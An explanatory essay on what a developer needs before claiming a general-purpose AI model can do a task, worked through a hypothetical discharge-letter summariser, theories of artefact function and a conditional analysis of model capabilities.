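# What a Developer Must Know Before Claiming That a General-Purpose AI Can Perform a Task

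## What a developer asserts by saying that a model can do a task

A capability claim is a statement in an advertisement, research paper or technical document that an AI model, or a product built on one, can do something. Many such claims now concern general-purpose models, which developers train without one specific task in mind and people use for many. The best-known are large language models, which produce text in response to text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by over 100 independent experts, contrasts general-purpose AI with systems specialised for "one specific function or domain".

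People act on capability claims. A hospital may buy a system because its developer said it can explain a diagnosis, and a small firm may let one draft its contracts. How much evidence the developer should have depends on what the claim means, and the word "can" is imprecise.

### Specification first or training first

In ordinary engineering, the claim that a product can do a task has a fairly firm meaning, because engineers write down what the product should do before they build it. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) divide this description into a statement specification, which describes what the task should accomplish, and a solution specification, which describes how to verify the result. For a radio, the statement specification is the circuit schematic, and the solution specification is the voltage and amperage expected at various points in the circuit. A technician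 can check the manufacturer's claim that the radio works by measuring these values with a meter.

Users often type a request to a language model in everyday language when nobody has decided in advance what a correct answer would look like. Stoica and colleagues point out that without a clear specification, it is hard even to determine whether the system is performing the task correctly.

Developers of a general-purpose model also work in a different order. They begin with pre-training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. They then refine the model with further training, combine it with other software and release it. They have some specification, because they test the model against targets during the later training, but those targets cover a small part of what people go on to ask for. Some uses are discovered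 only when somebody tries a new way of asking. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, offers a way to describe such discoveries. A prompt, the text that a user gives the model, picks out one mapping from inputs to outputs among the vast number that the model can compute. Nobody need have trained the model on that mapping in particular. The mapping that the writer of the prompt intended may differ from the one that the prompt induces, so a tester has to find out how closely the two agree. (The "function" in Schlangen's title is a mathematical mapping and has nothing to do with purpose.)

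### The discharge letter

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to say that its model "can summarise hospital discharge letters for patients". These letters record the diagnosis, treatment, medication and follow-up after a hospital stay. Doctors write them mainly for other clinicians, and patients often misunderstand them. The developer did not build the model for this job, but an employee pasted in a letter, asked for a plain version and liked the result.

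The claim does not specify what kind of summary the model can write or how plain the language has to be. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, an evaluation on real hospital data, separates two tasks that the word "summarise" could cover: summaries of about 300 words for health professionals, tested on 40 letters, and patient-friendly notes, tested on 14. A model might do well at one and badly at the other. *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* reports that the American Medical Association recommends a sixth-grade reading level for patient-friendly notes, while the US National Institutes of Health recommends a seventh- to eighth-grade level.

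Content is harder to specify than reading level. Schlangen classes summarising as a transformation task, in which the output holds only information that the input already contains. But a patient who has never heard of diabetic kidney disease needs an explanation of it. If the letter doesn't include one, a useful summary has to add it, and a tester who only compares the summary with the letter cannot tell whether the addition is true.

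### Function and capability

An artefact's function is what it is for, as distinct from the other things it can do. *Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a flathead screwdriver, whose function is to drive screws, which it was made to do. The screwdriver can also open paint cans, and this is one of its capabilities if people have an interest in using it that way. On this account, every function is a capability, but an artefact can have many other capabilities. An owner can also overlook a capability. FedEx had been providing logistics services for years before it realised that it had a separate logistics capability to sell.

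The word "capability" needs a narrower meaning for AI models. A model's capability is what it would reliably succeed at under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has asked it to. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise ties capabilities to "specific conditions". Using "ability" instead would imply that the model is an agent, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves that term for agents. Whether a language model is an agent is a separate dispute.

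The developer's model may well be able to summarise discharge letters. If the developer advertises it for that use, the developer is also telling hospitals that this is what the model is for, and needs separate grounds for that claim.

A developer can get grounds for the claim from a capability evaluation, which is a planned test of whether, how well and under what conditions a model does a task. The employee who pasted in a letter and liked the result did not carry out such an evaluation, because they had no fixed set of letters, no criterion of success and no record of failures.

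### The model and the product

A product combines one or more models with the instructions, tools, filters and interface through which people use them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that includes several models, a chat interface, web access and other software.

"The model can" and "the product can" are different claims, and either can be true while the other is false. A product with web access can look up a new drug that was absent from the model's training data, while a cautious filter may block medical text that the model would have handled well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar distinction for people, between narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal constitution, and wide abilities, which also depend on the agent's surroundings. Suppose two hospitals run identical copies of a model. One has built it into a system that checks whether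 every appointment in the letter appears in the summary, and the other gives its staff only a chat window. Only the first hospital's product can catch a missing appointment.

A test is evidence about the system that was tested, including any prompt or human review. Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a structured prompt and used its output unchanged, so their results concern the model with that prompt. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, took their letters from an earlier project that used both a prompting strategy and human review. A developer whose product has no human reviewer should be careful about citing the second study to support claims about that product.

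### Six claims in one sentence

Even when the task and the product are specified, "it can summarise discharge letters for patients" may mean any of several things. Saying that it cannot is a further claim with its own requirements.

| What the developer may mean | What would need to be true |
|---|---|
| It has done the task once | At least one output met the criterion of success |
| It can do it under the best conditions | With the most favourable inputs, prompt, tools and computing time, it succeeds by more than luck |
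| It does it reliably | It succeeds at a stated high rate, on repeated runs and across the inputs that the claim covers |
| It does it for ordinary users | People without special skill get the intended result where they would really use it |
| It is fit to be relied on for this purpose | Failures are rare and mild enough for what hangs on the result, given the checks around it |
| It cannot do it | No prompt, tool or other set-up within stated limits would bring success |

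A demonstration usually shows only that the model succeeded once. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, imagines a blindfolded novice, standing on one leg, who solves a Rubik's cube by luck. In a weak sense the novice was able to do it, but nobody would expect them to do it again. Even confirming that a model has summarized one discharge letter successfully takes some checking, because a summary can read well and still leave out a change of medication.

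To find out what the model can do under the best conditions, the developer might choose short, cleanly typed letters, have specialists refine the prompt and allow the model extra computing time. Researchers call this elicitation. It is legitimate, and the result is worth knowing, as long as the developer states the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a comparable case, a tennis player who can hit a serve only with little wind, a well-kept court and no distractions. The player has an ability to serve, but a very local one. A hospital told only that the model can do the task will probably assume that the claim covers its own letters, which contain abbreviations and describe patients with four diseases at once.

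Kikkert illustrates the two sides of reliability with two surgeons, one who has the higher success rate at an operation overall and another who does better with one type of patient. The developer has to ask both whether the model would succeed again with the same letter and whether it would succeed with different letters.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, meaning that the models used tools and took actions to complete tasks. They ran each task five times and found that agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. A system with an 80% chance of success on each independent run has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only about a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. A developer who reports the best of five runs would therefore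 describe the same system very differently from one who requires five successes.

The required success rate matters just as much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most capable systems in late 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours. For 80% success, the tasks had to be much simpler, taking a person about 25 minutes. The choice of threshold alone could therefore change the length of task a system is said to handle about fivefold. These figures are already old, since the lengths were doubling roughly every seven months.

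Small risks also add up within a single task. Kikkert gives the example of a translator who has a slight chance of error in each sentence and so a large chance of error somewhere in the text. The same applies to discharge letters: in the study by Holderried and colleagues, physicians listed 24 pieces of safety-relevant information that a patient should take away from each letter. A model with a 99% chance of carrying over each piece, independently of the others, would produce a complete letter only about 79% of the time. GPT-4 left out 5 of the 72 pieces across three letters.

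Whether the model does the task for ordinary users depends partly on how well readers understand its output, and the evidence on this is encouraging. Holderried and colleagues gave 48 trained patient-actors both a standard letter and its GPT-4 version, in random order, and asked them to state the key information in their own words. They fully stated 45.7% of the points with the GPT-4 letter and 38.5% with the standard one. They missed 24.3% altogether with the GPT-4 letter and 34.8% with the standard one. But the researchers excluded the five points that GPT-4 had dropped, so the comparison covers only information that appeared in both letters.

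Bert and colleagues found a larger effect among 341 adults recruited online. The median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 with the GPT-4 letter and 2 with the original. A second study, of 791 medical and nursing students, also favoured GPT-4. The new letter did not significantly improve readers' identification of the follow-up appointment in either study, although this is one of the most important details for a patient to get right. The letters were synthetic, and the researchers call for validation with real letters and more diverse patients.

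In both projects, researchers wrote the prompts, so the results provide little evidence of how well a model does when a patient pastes a letter into a chat window and types their own request. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models can still produce different outcomes when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. A claim about ordinary users has to cover both the people who operate the product and those who read its output.

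Whether a model is fit to be relied on depends on what happens when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A nurse who goes through the summary with the patient can catch a missing drug, but nobody will catch it if the hospital sends the summary out automatically. The same evidence can therefore support one use and not another. The results from Holderried and colleagues give a hospital some reason to offer a GPT-4 letter alongside the standard one, but much less reason to replace the standard letter, which contained the five points that the GPT-4 version left out.

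Saying that a model cannot do something is the hardest of the six claims to establish. One success refutes it, while a failed test shows only that the model failed with those examples and that prompt. Suppose the developer tells hospitals that its model cannot summarise letters in Swahili, after trying a few with a single English prompt. The model might succeed with a better prompt or a translation tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes the same difficulty for dangerous tasks, where a mistaken claim of inability would do far more harm. In 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Safeguards can make it more plausible to say that the product cannot do a task than that the model cannot, although users still sometimes get past them by rephrasing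 a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

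## When a maker is justified in giving an artefact a function

Philosophers of technology have examined the kind of claim a developer makes when it tells hospitals what its model is for, though mostly with simpler examples such as hair dryers, aspirin and steam engines. Much of their work concerns what gives an artefact its function. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, of the technical universities in Eindhoven and Delft, ask when someone has adequate grounds for saying that an artefact has a function, which is closer to the developer's question.

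### Three older accounts of function

On the simplest account, an artefact's function is whatever its designer intends it to do. This account works well for inventions. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of Gideon Sundback's first zipper, which had the function of joining two edges of clothing even though no earlier zipper had done so.

But designers can intend anything. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. If intention were enough, the result would be a spacecraft, although matchsticks could never compose one. De Ridder objects that an account based on intention alone requires no evidence that the object can do what the designer intends. Some intentions also have nothing to do with use. Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing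 Plans of Use*, describe an engineer who designs a laser-guided saw partly to prove her skill, but proving her skill is not a function of the saw.

The causal-role account, which goes back to the philosopher Robert Cummins, defines a thing's function as what it actually contributes to some capacity of a larger system. The heart, for example, contributes to circulation by pumping blood. This rules out the matchstick spacecraft, but it also counts side effects as functions. Vermaas and Houkes point out that if functions depend only on physical behaviour, a saw can have the function of spreading sawdust. A worn-out light bulb is also a problem, because it contributes no light and so has no function on this account. As Artiga notes, something without a function cannot malfunction.

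Other philosophers borrow an account from biology, in which a thing's function depends on its history of selection. People kept making stone projectile points because the points killed animals, so killing animals is their function, even when a point is blunt. The first zipper is a difficult case for this account because it had no history of reproduction. A developer who accepted the account could not give a new product a function until people had used and copied the product for that purpose.

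*Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) sets four requirements for a theory of artefact functions. Such a theory should distinguish functions from accidental features, allow for malfunction, explain how functions relate to an artefact's physical make-up, and allow for radically new functions. None of the three older accounts meets all four requirements.

### Plans for using things

Vermaas and Houkes begin their account of design with the user's goal, whereas engineers usually describe design as turning a required function into an object that can perform it. Somebody with wet hair wants dry hair and need not think about functions. They need a use plan, which is a series of actions, including handling an artefact, that can achieve their goal. With a hairdryer, the plan is to plug it in, switch it on, move the warm air over the hair and switch it off. They also need to believe that the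 plan will work, that there is electricity, and that they have the skill. Afterwards they check their hair and decide whether to carry on, fetch a towel or give up.

On this analysis, designing is mainly constructing such plans for other people. The designer takes the users' goal, settles on the nearest consistent and viable version of it, and works out a plan to achieve it. If the plan requires an object that does not exist yet, the designer describes one. The designer then communicates the plan and observes whether users who follow it reach the goal. If they do not, the designer revises the plan, the object or the way of communicating. Vermaas and Houkes present this as an account of what a rational designer should believe and decide, and accept that real design work is often more erratic.

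Communicating a plan takes more than naming a function. When an airport installs explosive detectors, its staff need training in how to use them, not just an explanation of what they are for. For a household product, pictures on the box or the shape of a handle may be enough to show how to use it.

A person can therefore be a designer without making anything new. People first took aspirin occasionally, in a high dose, as a painkiller. Later a second plan became established, in which people take a lower dose every day to prevent blood clots. Houkes and Vermaas conclude that the same tablet is a painkiller under one plan and a blood thinner under the other. In *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, Houkes (2008) argues that the analysis can accommodate creative use and serendipity in general.

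Vermaas and Houkes distinguish two ways of finding a new use for an existing artefact. Professional redesign draws on technological knowledge and systematic experience with the artefact, while innovative use draws only on everyday knowledge. The employee who tried the model on one discharge letter was an innovative user. The developer who advertises the model to hospitals presents this use as professional redesign, and so needs systematic experience with the model.

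### The ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas built their theory of function on use plans. They call it the ICE theory because it combines elements of the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist accounts, as Houkes and Vermaas explain in *The ICE-function theory* (2010). In the concise version in *Produced to Use*, the theory concerns a person who ascribes to an item *x* the capacity to do something, call it φ, as a function. The ascription is relative to a use plan *p* and an account *A*, which is the body of evidence and argument the person can draw on. It is justified if and only if:

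- **I.** The person believes that *x* has the capacity to φ, and that *p* achieves its goals partly because of this capacity.
- **C.** The person can justify both beliefs on the basis of *A*.
- **E.** The person has communicated *p* to others and testified to these beliefs, or has received *p* along with testimony that the designer holds them.

De Ridder quotes an earlier version, from 2004, in which condition E is stricter about the designers. They must have intentionally selected *x* for its capacity to φ and intentionally communicated the plan.

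A physician who prescribes a placebo does not satisfy condition I. The physician may expect the patient to feel better, but does not believe the pill has the capacity to treat the illness, and so cannot justifiably ascribe that function to it.

Someone who hangs an old horseshoe over the door may sincerely believe that it brings luck, and may have learned the practice from others. But they typically cannot justify the belief, so the ascription fails condition C. Someone who does not share the belief can still report that other people ascribe this function to horseshoes, without ascribing it themselves.

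A light switch can detonate gas that has leaked into a kitchen. An engineer can believe this and explain how the spark ignites the gas. But no designer selected the switch for this capacity or taught anyone a plan for using it that way, so condition E rules out detonating gas as a function of the switch.

The matchstick spacecraft fails condition C because its designer has no good reason to believe it would work. If the designer doesn't even believe that, it fails condition I instead. The first zipper meets both conditions, because Sundback could have had good reasons for his beliefs about it before anyone else owned one.

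The account *A* can take different forms depending on who is speaking. De Ridder allows a new user to rely on simple testimony or the words on the package. People who like to take their appliances apart can add some practical insight into how those appliances work. Engineers typically have full scientific and technological explanations, and often experience from testing prototypes. De Ridder regards an explanation of how an artefact works as very good evidence that it does work, but accepts other evidence too, since otherwise only expert engineers could be justified in saying what anything is for.

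### Proper functions and malfunction

An artefact's proper function is the capacity that sets the standard for how it ought to behave, and everything else it can do is accidental. De Ridder illustrates the difference with Newcomen's steam engine, which drove water pumps. An engineer can work out from the boiler, valve, piston and beam that the engine can drive a pump. The engineer could also work out that it can tear things apart, but couldn't tell from the machinery which of these capacities is its proper function.

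*Produced to Use*, by Houkes and Vermaas, defines proper use as carrying out a use plan that a society has institutionalised, typically because acknowledged designers constructed and communicated it. Houkes and Vermaas judge whether a use follows the designer's plan separately from whether it is rational, so proper use may still be a bad idea. Soothing a baby with the sound of a hair dryer is improper but rational, while drying one's hair in the shower is neither. Users can only hope that the official plan is as safe and effective as the designers believe. A developer can make a use of its model proper by endorsing it, but the endorsement is not evidence that the use works.

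The theory must be adjusted to cover malfunction. De Ridder imagines a practical joker who secretly removes the microphone from a phone. Until the owner finds out, they can justifiably, though wrongly, believe that the phone will carry their voice. Afterwards they no longer believe it, and under condition I they could no longer say that the phone is for making calls. De Ridder therefore amends the condition so that the person need only believe that the artefact has *or should have* the capacity. The owner can say that the phone would have worked if nobody had interfered with it.

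To use this amendment, the owner needs grounds for the "should". The phone has a design, and anybody who knows it can point to the missing part. De Ridder notes that people can find the cause of a malfunction only by comparing what the artefact does with how it was supposed to work.

### Relying on the designer's word

Most people who use a phone could not explain how it works. De Ridder argues that they can still be justified in saying what it is for and how it ought to behave, because they can rely on its designers. If a car has started every morning for a year and then fails to start, the owner's past experience gives them some reason to say that it ought to start. Their belief that competent engineers designed it for transport gives them a stronger reason, which they would have had even on the first morning. If the same car has regularly lulled a child to sleep and one day does not, the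 owner has only experience to go on, and so has less reason to say that it ought to have done so.

De Ridder argues that users can take a designer's word about an artefact's function, without other evidence, if the "competence assumption" holds. The assumption is that designers usually have correct beliefs about how their artefacts work, that they build them skilfully, and that they communicate truthfully about their functions. Users may also take the designer's word at second hand, from a label, a salesperson or a sister who has just bought the same thing. De Ridder thinks the assumption is warranted in our society, partly because users have legal rights against designers, who face sanctions if they fail.

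Relying on the designer's word saves everyone a great deal of work, but it also concentrates responsibility on the designer. Thousands of users may base their beliefs on what the designer told them, and if the designer had no good evidence, the users' agreement doesn't provide any.

### Objections to the theory

Engineers often seem to ascribe functions from physical structure, without considering anyone's plans. For example, someone who opens an unfamiliar radio may immediately recognise an amplifier. Vermaas (2006), in *The physical connection*, accepts that engineers can ascribe functions to components from their physical structure alone. For the artefact as a whole, however, they have to consider the goals for which people use it and the actions that make up this use. Kroes (2001), in *Technical Functions as Dispositions*, likewise rejects the view that a function is just a disposition,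 like the fragility of glass.

The handbook chapter *Use Plans* (2020) discusses another difficulty, which is that people often respond to the situation in front of them instead of following a plan. This is true of people typing into a chat window. Vermaas and Houkes can reply that they are reconstructing what would make an action rational, which does not require the person to have gone through the steps consciously. Still, before claiming that users will succeed, a developer should find out what they actually type.

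In *Of marigold beer*, Preston (2003) argues that theories based on intention, including Vermaas and Houkes's, fail their own first requirement, which is to separate proper functions from accidental features. The worry is understandable, since anybody can think up a plan for using an artefact and tell a friend. In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas reply that some plans have more social standing than others. Using a screwdriver to open paint cans, for example, has less standing than using it to drive screws. They concede that this answer works less well for mobile phones and organisers with ever more features, which either play a role in many definite plans or have no clear role in any. A general-purpose model is a more extreme case of the same problem.

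Another criticism concerns the word "ascribe", which can mean either describing a function that something already has or conferring one on it. A nurse who explains what a thermometer is for is describing its function, while a manufacturer that launches a new device is partly conferring one. Artiga classes the ICE theory as an account of when people are justified in ascribing functions, not of what it is for an artefact to have one. Vaccari (2011) makes a similar complaint about the wider research programme that includes the theory, which he finds valuable on the knowledge involved in design and use but unpersuasive on what artefacts are.

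This is a serious limitation for a metaphysics of artefacts, but it matters much less for capability claims, where the question is what a developer may tell people. Under the ICE theory, ascribing a function includes a belief about what the artefact can do, and nobody can make that belief true by deciding it. A developer therefore cannot use the ambiguity to defend a capability claim by saying that it was only deciding what its product is for, and that a decision cannot be false.

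Speech-act accounts of function develop the idea of conferring. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished between the literal content of an utterance, what the speaker conventionally does in making it, and its actual effects. Suppose the developer publishes the sentence "Our product summarises discharge letters for patients". The sentence describes the product. In publishing it, the developer also recommends a use to hospitals, and as a result a ward may stop writing its own summaries. A speech-act account can explain how an announcement makes a use official and how later users can depart from it. Condition C addresses the separate question of whether the developer had enough evidence to make the announcement, so the two approaches are compatible on this point.

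Artiga also challenges the demand for evidence. Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic flu remedy, contains about one part of duck offal to 10^400 parts of water. Artiga argues that scientists who object that it cannot cure anything assume that it has a function and say that it cannot fulfil it. On Artiga's theory, a clear case of function requires both that somebody with control over the object intends the effect and that people have reproduced such objects because of that effect. Either condition is probably enough for a marginal case. Artiga may well be right about what it takes to *have* a function, but the seller of the remedy still has no justification for telling customers that it works.

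In *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, Vaesen (2011) argues that philosophers pay too much attention to function and too little to the other things people want from artefacts. His example is the Tricho System, which a Dr Geyser developed in the 1920s to remove unwanted hair by exposing the face to X-rays for four minutes at a time, often weekly for months. The device performed its function, but it also caused radiation dermatitis and skin cancer. Vaesen advises against redefining the function as "safe hair removal", because the list of things a device should not do is endless. He prefers to treat safety as a separate consideration, along with reliability and efficiency. A developer may therefore have adequate grounds for ascribing a function to a product but not for calling it fit to rely on.

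### What fixes a language model's function

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model gets its function from its original training, from later tuning or from use. Most are interested in whether the model's outputs or internal states represent things in the world, but their answers are also relevant to what a developer may say the model is for.

The obvious first candidate for a general-purpose model's function is the task developers first train it to do, which is to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. *Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 paper that explains the models' behaviour through this task, describes its approach as part of a long tradition in cognitive science of understanding a system by the function it performs. But if prediction were the model's only function, summarising a discharge letter would just be something it happens to do.

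Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that later tuning can change a model's function, and they compare two household products. Play-Doh started out as a wallpaper cleaner. After children played with it, the manufacturer began to sell it as a toy and added colours and moulds, and its function changed. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but they say there is little evidence that the company ever improved the basic product for that purpose. They conclude that it is still just a water displacer, although a good lubricant. They think language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice.

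*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) casts more doubt on how much tuning explains. It argues that tuning is not what makes today's models impressive, since people who used large models such as GPT-3 before any tuning could already see what they were capable of. The paper is about whether the models' words refer to anything, but the observation also matters here, because if a model had a capacity before anyone tuned it, the tuning is not what shows that the capacity exists.

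The conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* bases an AI system's functions on people's purposes. A system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever task its developers trained it on. The abstract also responds to Hurshman, who argues that the parts of an opaque neural network have no functions derived from intention, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how these parts work. It gives the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because of minerals that form fracture-resistant plates. The Romans knew nothing of these plates, but the minerals still had the function of forming them, because this contributed to what the builders wanted from the concrete.

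These views differ on whether the discharge-letter model has the function of summarising such letters. Suppose its developer tuned it to follow requests in general and never adjusted it for medical letters. The reasoning about WD-40 implies that the model may be good at summarising discharge letters without being for it. The reasoning about aspirin implies that a suitable use plan is enough to give the model this function, even if nobody changes the model. The model acquires the deployment function as soon as a hospital uses it to summarise letters.

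The verdict on aspirin is the most useful for judging a capability claim. Tuning a model for a task shows what the developer intended, but the tuned model may still leave out a patient's medication, and an untuned model may do better. Deployment functions are even easier to assign, since their definition, like the account that allowed the matchstick spacecraft, requires no evidence. That may be acceptable in a theory of what AI systems represent, but a developer cannot use the definition to decide when recommending a use is justified.

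### The discharge-letter model under the three conditions

The application to the discharge letter below goes beyond what Houkes and Vermaas wrote. They define functions as physicochemical capacities and have in mind objects such as screwdrivers and mobile phones. They also thought their analysis of design was less suited to software, where designers may focus on what the program can do and much less on plans for using it. But a developer who advertises a model to hospitals for a particular task does propose a use, so it is reasonable to ask the developer what the plan is.

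The plan might be for a nurse to paste the discharge letter into the product with a prompt the developer supplies, compare the summary with the letter, correct any mistakes, and go through the summary with the patient. The goal is for the patient to understand their diagnosis, medication and follow-up.

Condition I requires the developer to believe that the product can summarise the letters and that the plan succeeds partly because of this capacity. The first belief is easy to form after a few good results. The second is less obvious if the nurse rewrites half of every summary, since the patient may then understand the letter mostly because of the nurse. Human reviewers also checked the letters in the study by Holderried and colleagues, so they may deserve some of the credit for those results.

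The developer can satisfy Condition E even though nobody selected this capacity when training the model, because the aspirin case shows that selection can come later. Once the developer has noticed the capacity, it can choose the model for this purpose, write a plan and teach that plan to hospitals. Advertising that the product "helps with any document" would not satisfy the condition, because it gives a nurse no more guidance than the airport staff received with their explosive detectors.

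Condition C is the hardest to meet. The engineer who designs a hair dryer knows what the heating element and the fan do and why they produce warm air. When a prototype works, this knowledge gives the engineer reason to expect that other dryers of the same design will work too, including on other people's hair. A developer who discovered a capacity by accident usually has no comparable explanation. It has seen good summaries of some letters, but nothing it knows about the model's construction assures it that the model will do as well on the next letter, which has twice as many drugs and a page of abbreviations.

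The developer can still satisfy condition C, because the justification need not be an explanation. Roman builders could have defended their claims about concrete by pointing to structures that had stood in the sea for years. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defends "computational reliabilism", which justifies trust in an opaque algorithm by indicators of its reliability, without requiring insight into its inner workings. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) proposes that developers should explain such an algorithm as a product with a goal and a domain of application, and give a measure of how far it achieves the goal. For the discharge letters, that would mean specifying the kinds of letter and patient, and reporting how often patients came away with the right information. Without an explanation to extend the results to other cases, the trials have to cover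 the range of letters in the claim, and the employee's single letter covers almost none of it.

The allowance for malfunction offers little help to a developer who found a capacity in a product instead of designing it. The owner of the broken phone can say that its microphone should work because the phone was designed to have one. If the AI product leaves out a change of medication, the developer may have no design to support the claim that it should include such changes. Unless good evidence shows that the product normally includes them, the omission may simply be a limit of what it can do.

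The hospital can be justified even when the developer is not. If it reasonably believes that the developer is competent and has received the plan with the developer's assurance, it can satisfy all three conditions on the strength of that testimony. De Ridder's competence assumption may mislead the hospital, which trusts the developer because of its skill in building models. The developer may have built an excellent model and may honestly report what it believes, yet have no well-founded beliefs about discharge letters. Once the hospital learns that the claim rests on one letter, it can no longer take the developer's word and has to ask for better evidence or test the product on its own letters.

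## What it means for a model to have a capability

A hospital testing a product on its own letters must decide what result would show that the product can summarise them. The developer must decide this too, because under the ICE theory it needs a justified belief that its product has this capacity. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They call this the conditional analysis of model abilities.

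The idea has a long history in the philosophy of action, where a simple version holds that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that this version has well-known problems as a general theory of ability, but they borrow from it because they think a condition about trying solves a problem in testing models.

### Kevin and the Ming vases

Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The simplest test is to hand Kevin one vase and ask whether it is genuine, but he might guess correctly. They also imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each piece of its output at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing any given text, including a perfect discharge summary, but it would be odd to say that it can summarise. A tester therefore needs to use many vases,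 or many letters.

A wrong answer doesn't settle whether a capability is present either. Kevin may know a great deal about vases and still fail because he is distracted or the room is dark. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies the distinction to language models and concludes that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out a capability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of testing whether a model can keep track of someone's false belief. A model that hasn't been tuned after its initial training may be unable to answer in the required format, yet the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show that it has the competence.

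Now suppose Kevin sorts a hundred vases correctly in good light. He may have seen these vases before and memorised their labels. Or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, and in this collection the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. He would then mistake a well-kept forgery for a genuine vase. BERT, an early language model, similarly scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Researchers found that simple shortcuts explained much of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples written so that the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

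Harding and Sharadin suggest that people in machine learning usually use a simpler definition, under which a model can do a task if it does it reliably under some set of conditions. By this definition, Kevin can still detect forgeries even if he fails on a bad day in a dark room. But he would also count as detecting forgeries when he is only sorting vases by wear, which the condition about trying is meant to rule out.

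### The formal statement

In slightly simplified wording, the analysis is:

> *M* is able to φ_c if and only if, under some set of background conditions *B*, the following holds reliably across queries *q*: if the best explanation of *M*'s output is that it is directed at φ_c-ing, then *M* succeeds at φ_c-ing.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ***M*** is the model.
- **φ** (phi) is the task, such as summarising discharge letters for patients.
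- ***c*** is the evaluator's decision about what counts as an instance of the task and what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin call it an operationalisation construct, and φ_c is the task understood in this way.
- ***q*** is a query, meaning one instance of the task, such as one letter. It differs from the model's input, because an evaluator can put the same letter into many different prompts.
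- ***B*** is everything else about the test that could vary. For Kevin this includes the lighting and the time he has with each vase. For a language model it includes the prompt.

The "if" clause stands in for "trying". A language model may have no intentions, so Harding and Sharadin define trying by what best explains the output. A good explanation of an output also predicts how the output would differ if the input were different, which gives them a behavioural test. An output is directed at the task if it changes when the evaluator alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the alteration doesn't matter.

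Suppose a user asks for the sum of 23 and 34 and the model answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, but not when the user rewords the question. If the user first tells the model to answer 57 to every question, the answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the model is probably repeating the number it was given. If the user instead keeps the sum in the prompt but asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may again answer 57, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" is likely to change the answer, even though the sum is the same.

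To test a model that summarizes discharge letters, an evaluator could change a drug's dose in the letter and check that the dose in the summary changes too. The evaluator could then replace the hospital's letterhead and check that the summary's medical content stays the same. A model that passes both checks but still writes a bad summary has attempted the task and failed.

Harding and Sharadin offer this as one possible test and acknowledge its limits. In some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may matter. The test also cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions, so researchers may sometimes have to examine the model's internal workings. Some scientists are more sceptical, and recommend that behaviour should not count as evidence of a cognitive capability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference.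 Rushing (2024) discusses this recommendation in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*. The dispute matters a great deal for claims that a model understands medicine, but less for a claim that its summaries contain the right drugs, which a pharmacist can check.

### What the evaluator has to decide

**What counts as the model.** The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every possible next token. To produce text, developers add a tokeniser, which splits the input into tokens, and a procedure for choosing tokens by their scores. Commercial developers often add hidden instructions and filters as well. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and treat the rest as background conditions, a choice they describe as largely a convention. Their guiding principle is that a component belongs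 to the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every test. They would count an elaborate system of linked model calls as a new model. A developer selling a finished product can apply the same principle by treating whatever it ships in every copy as part of the product.

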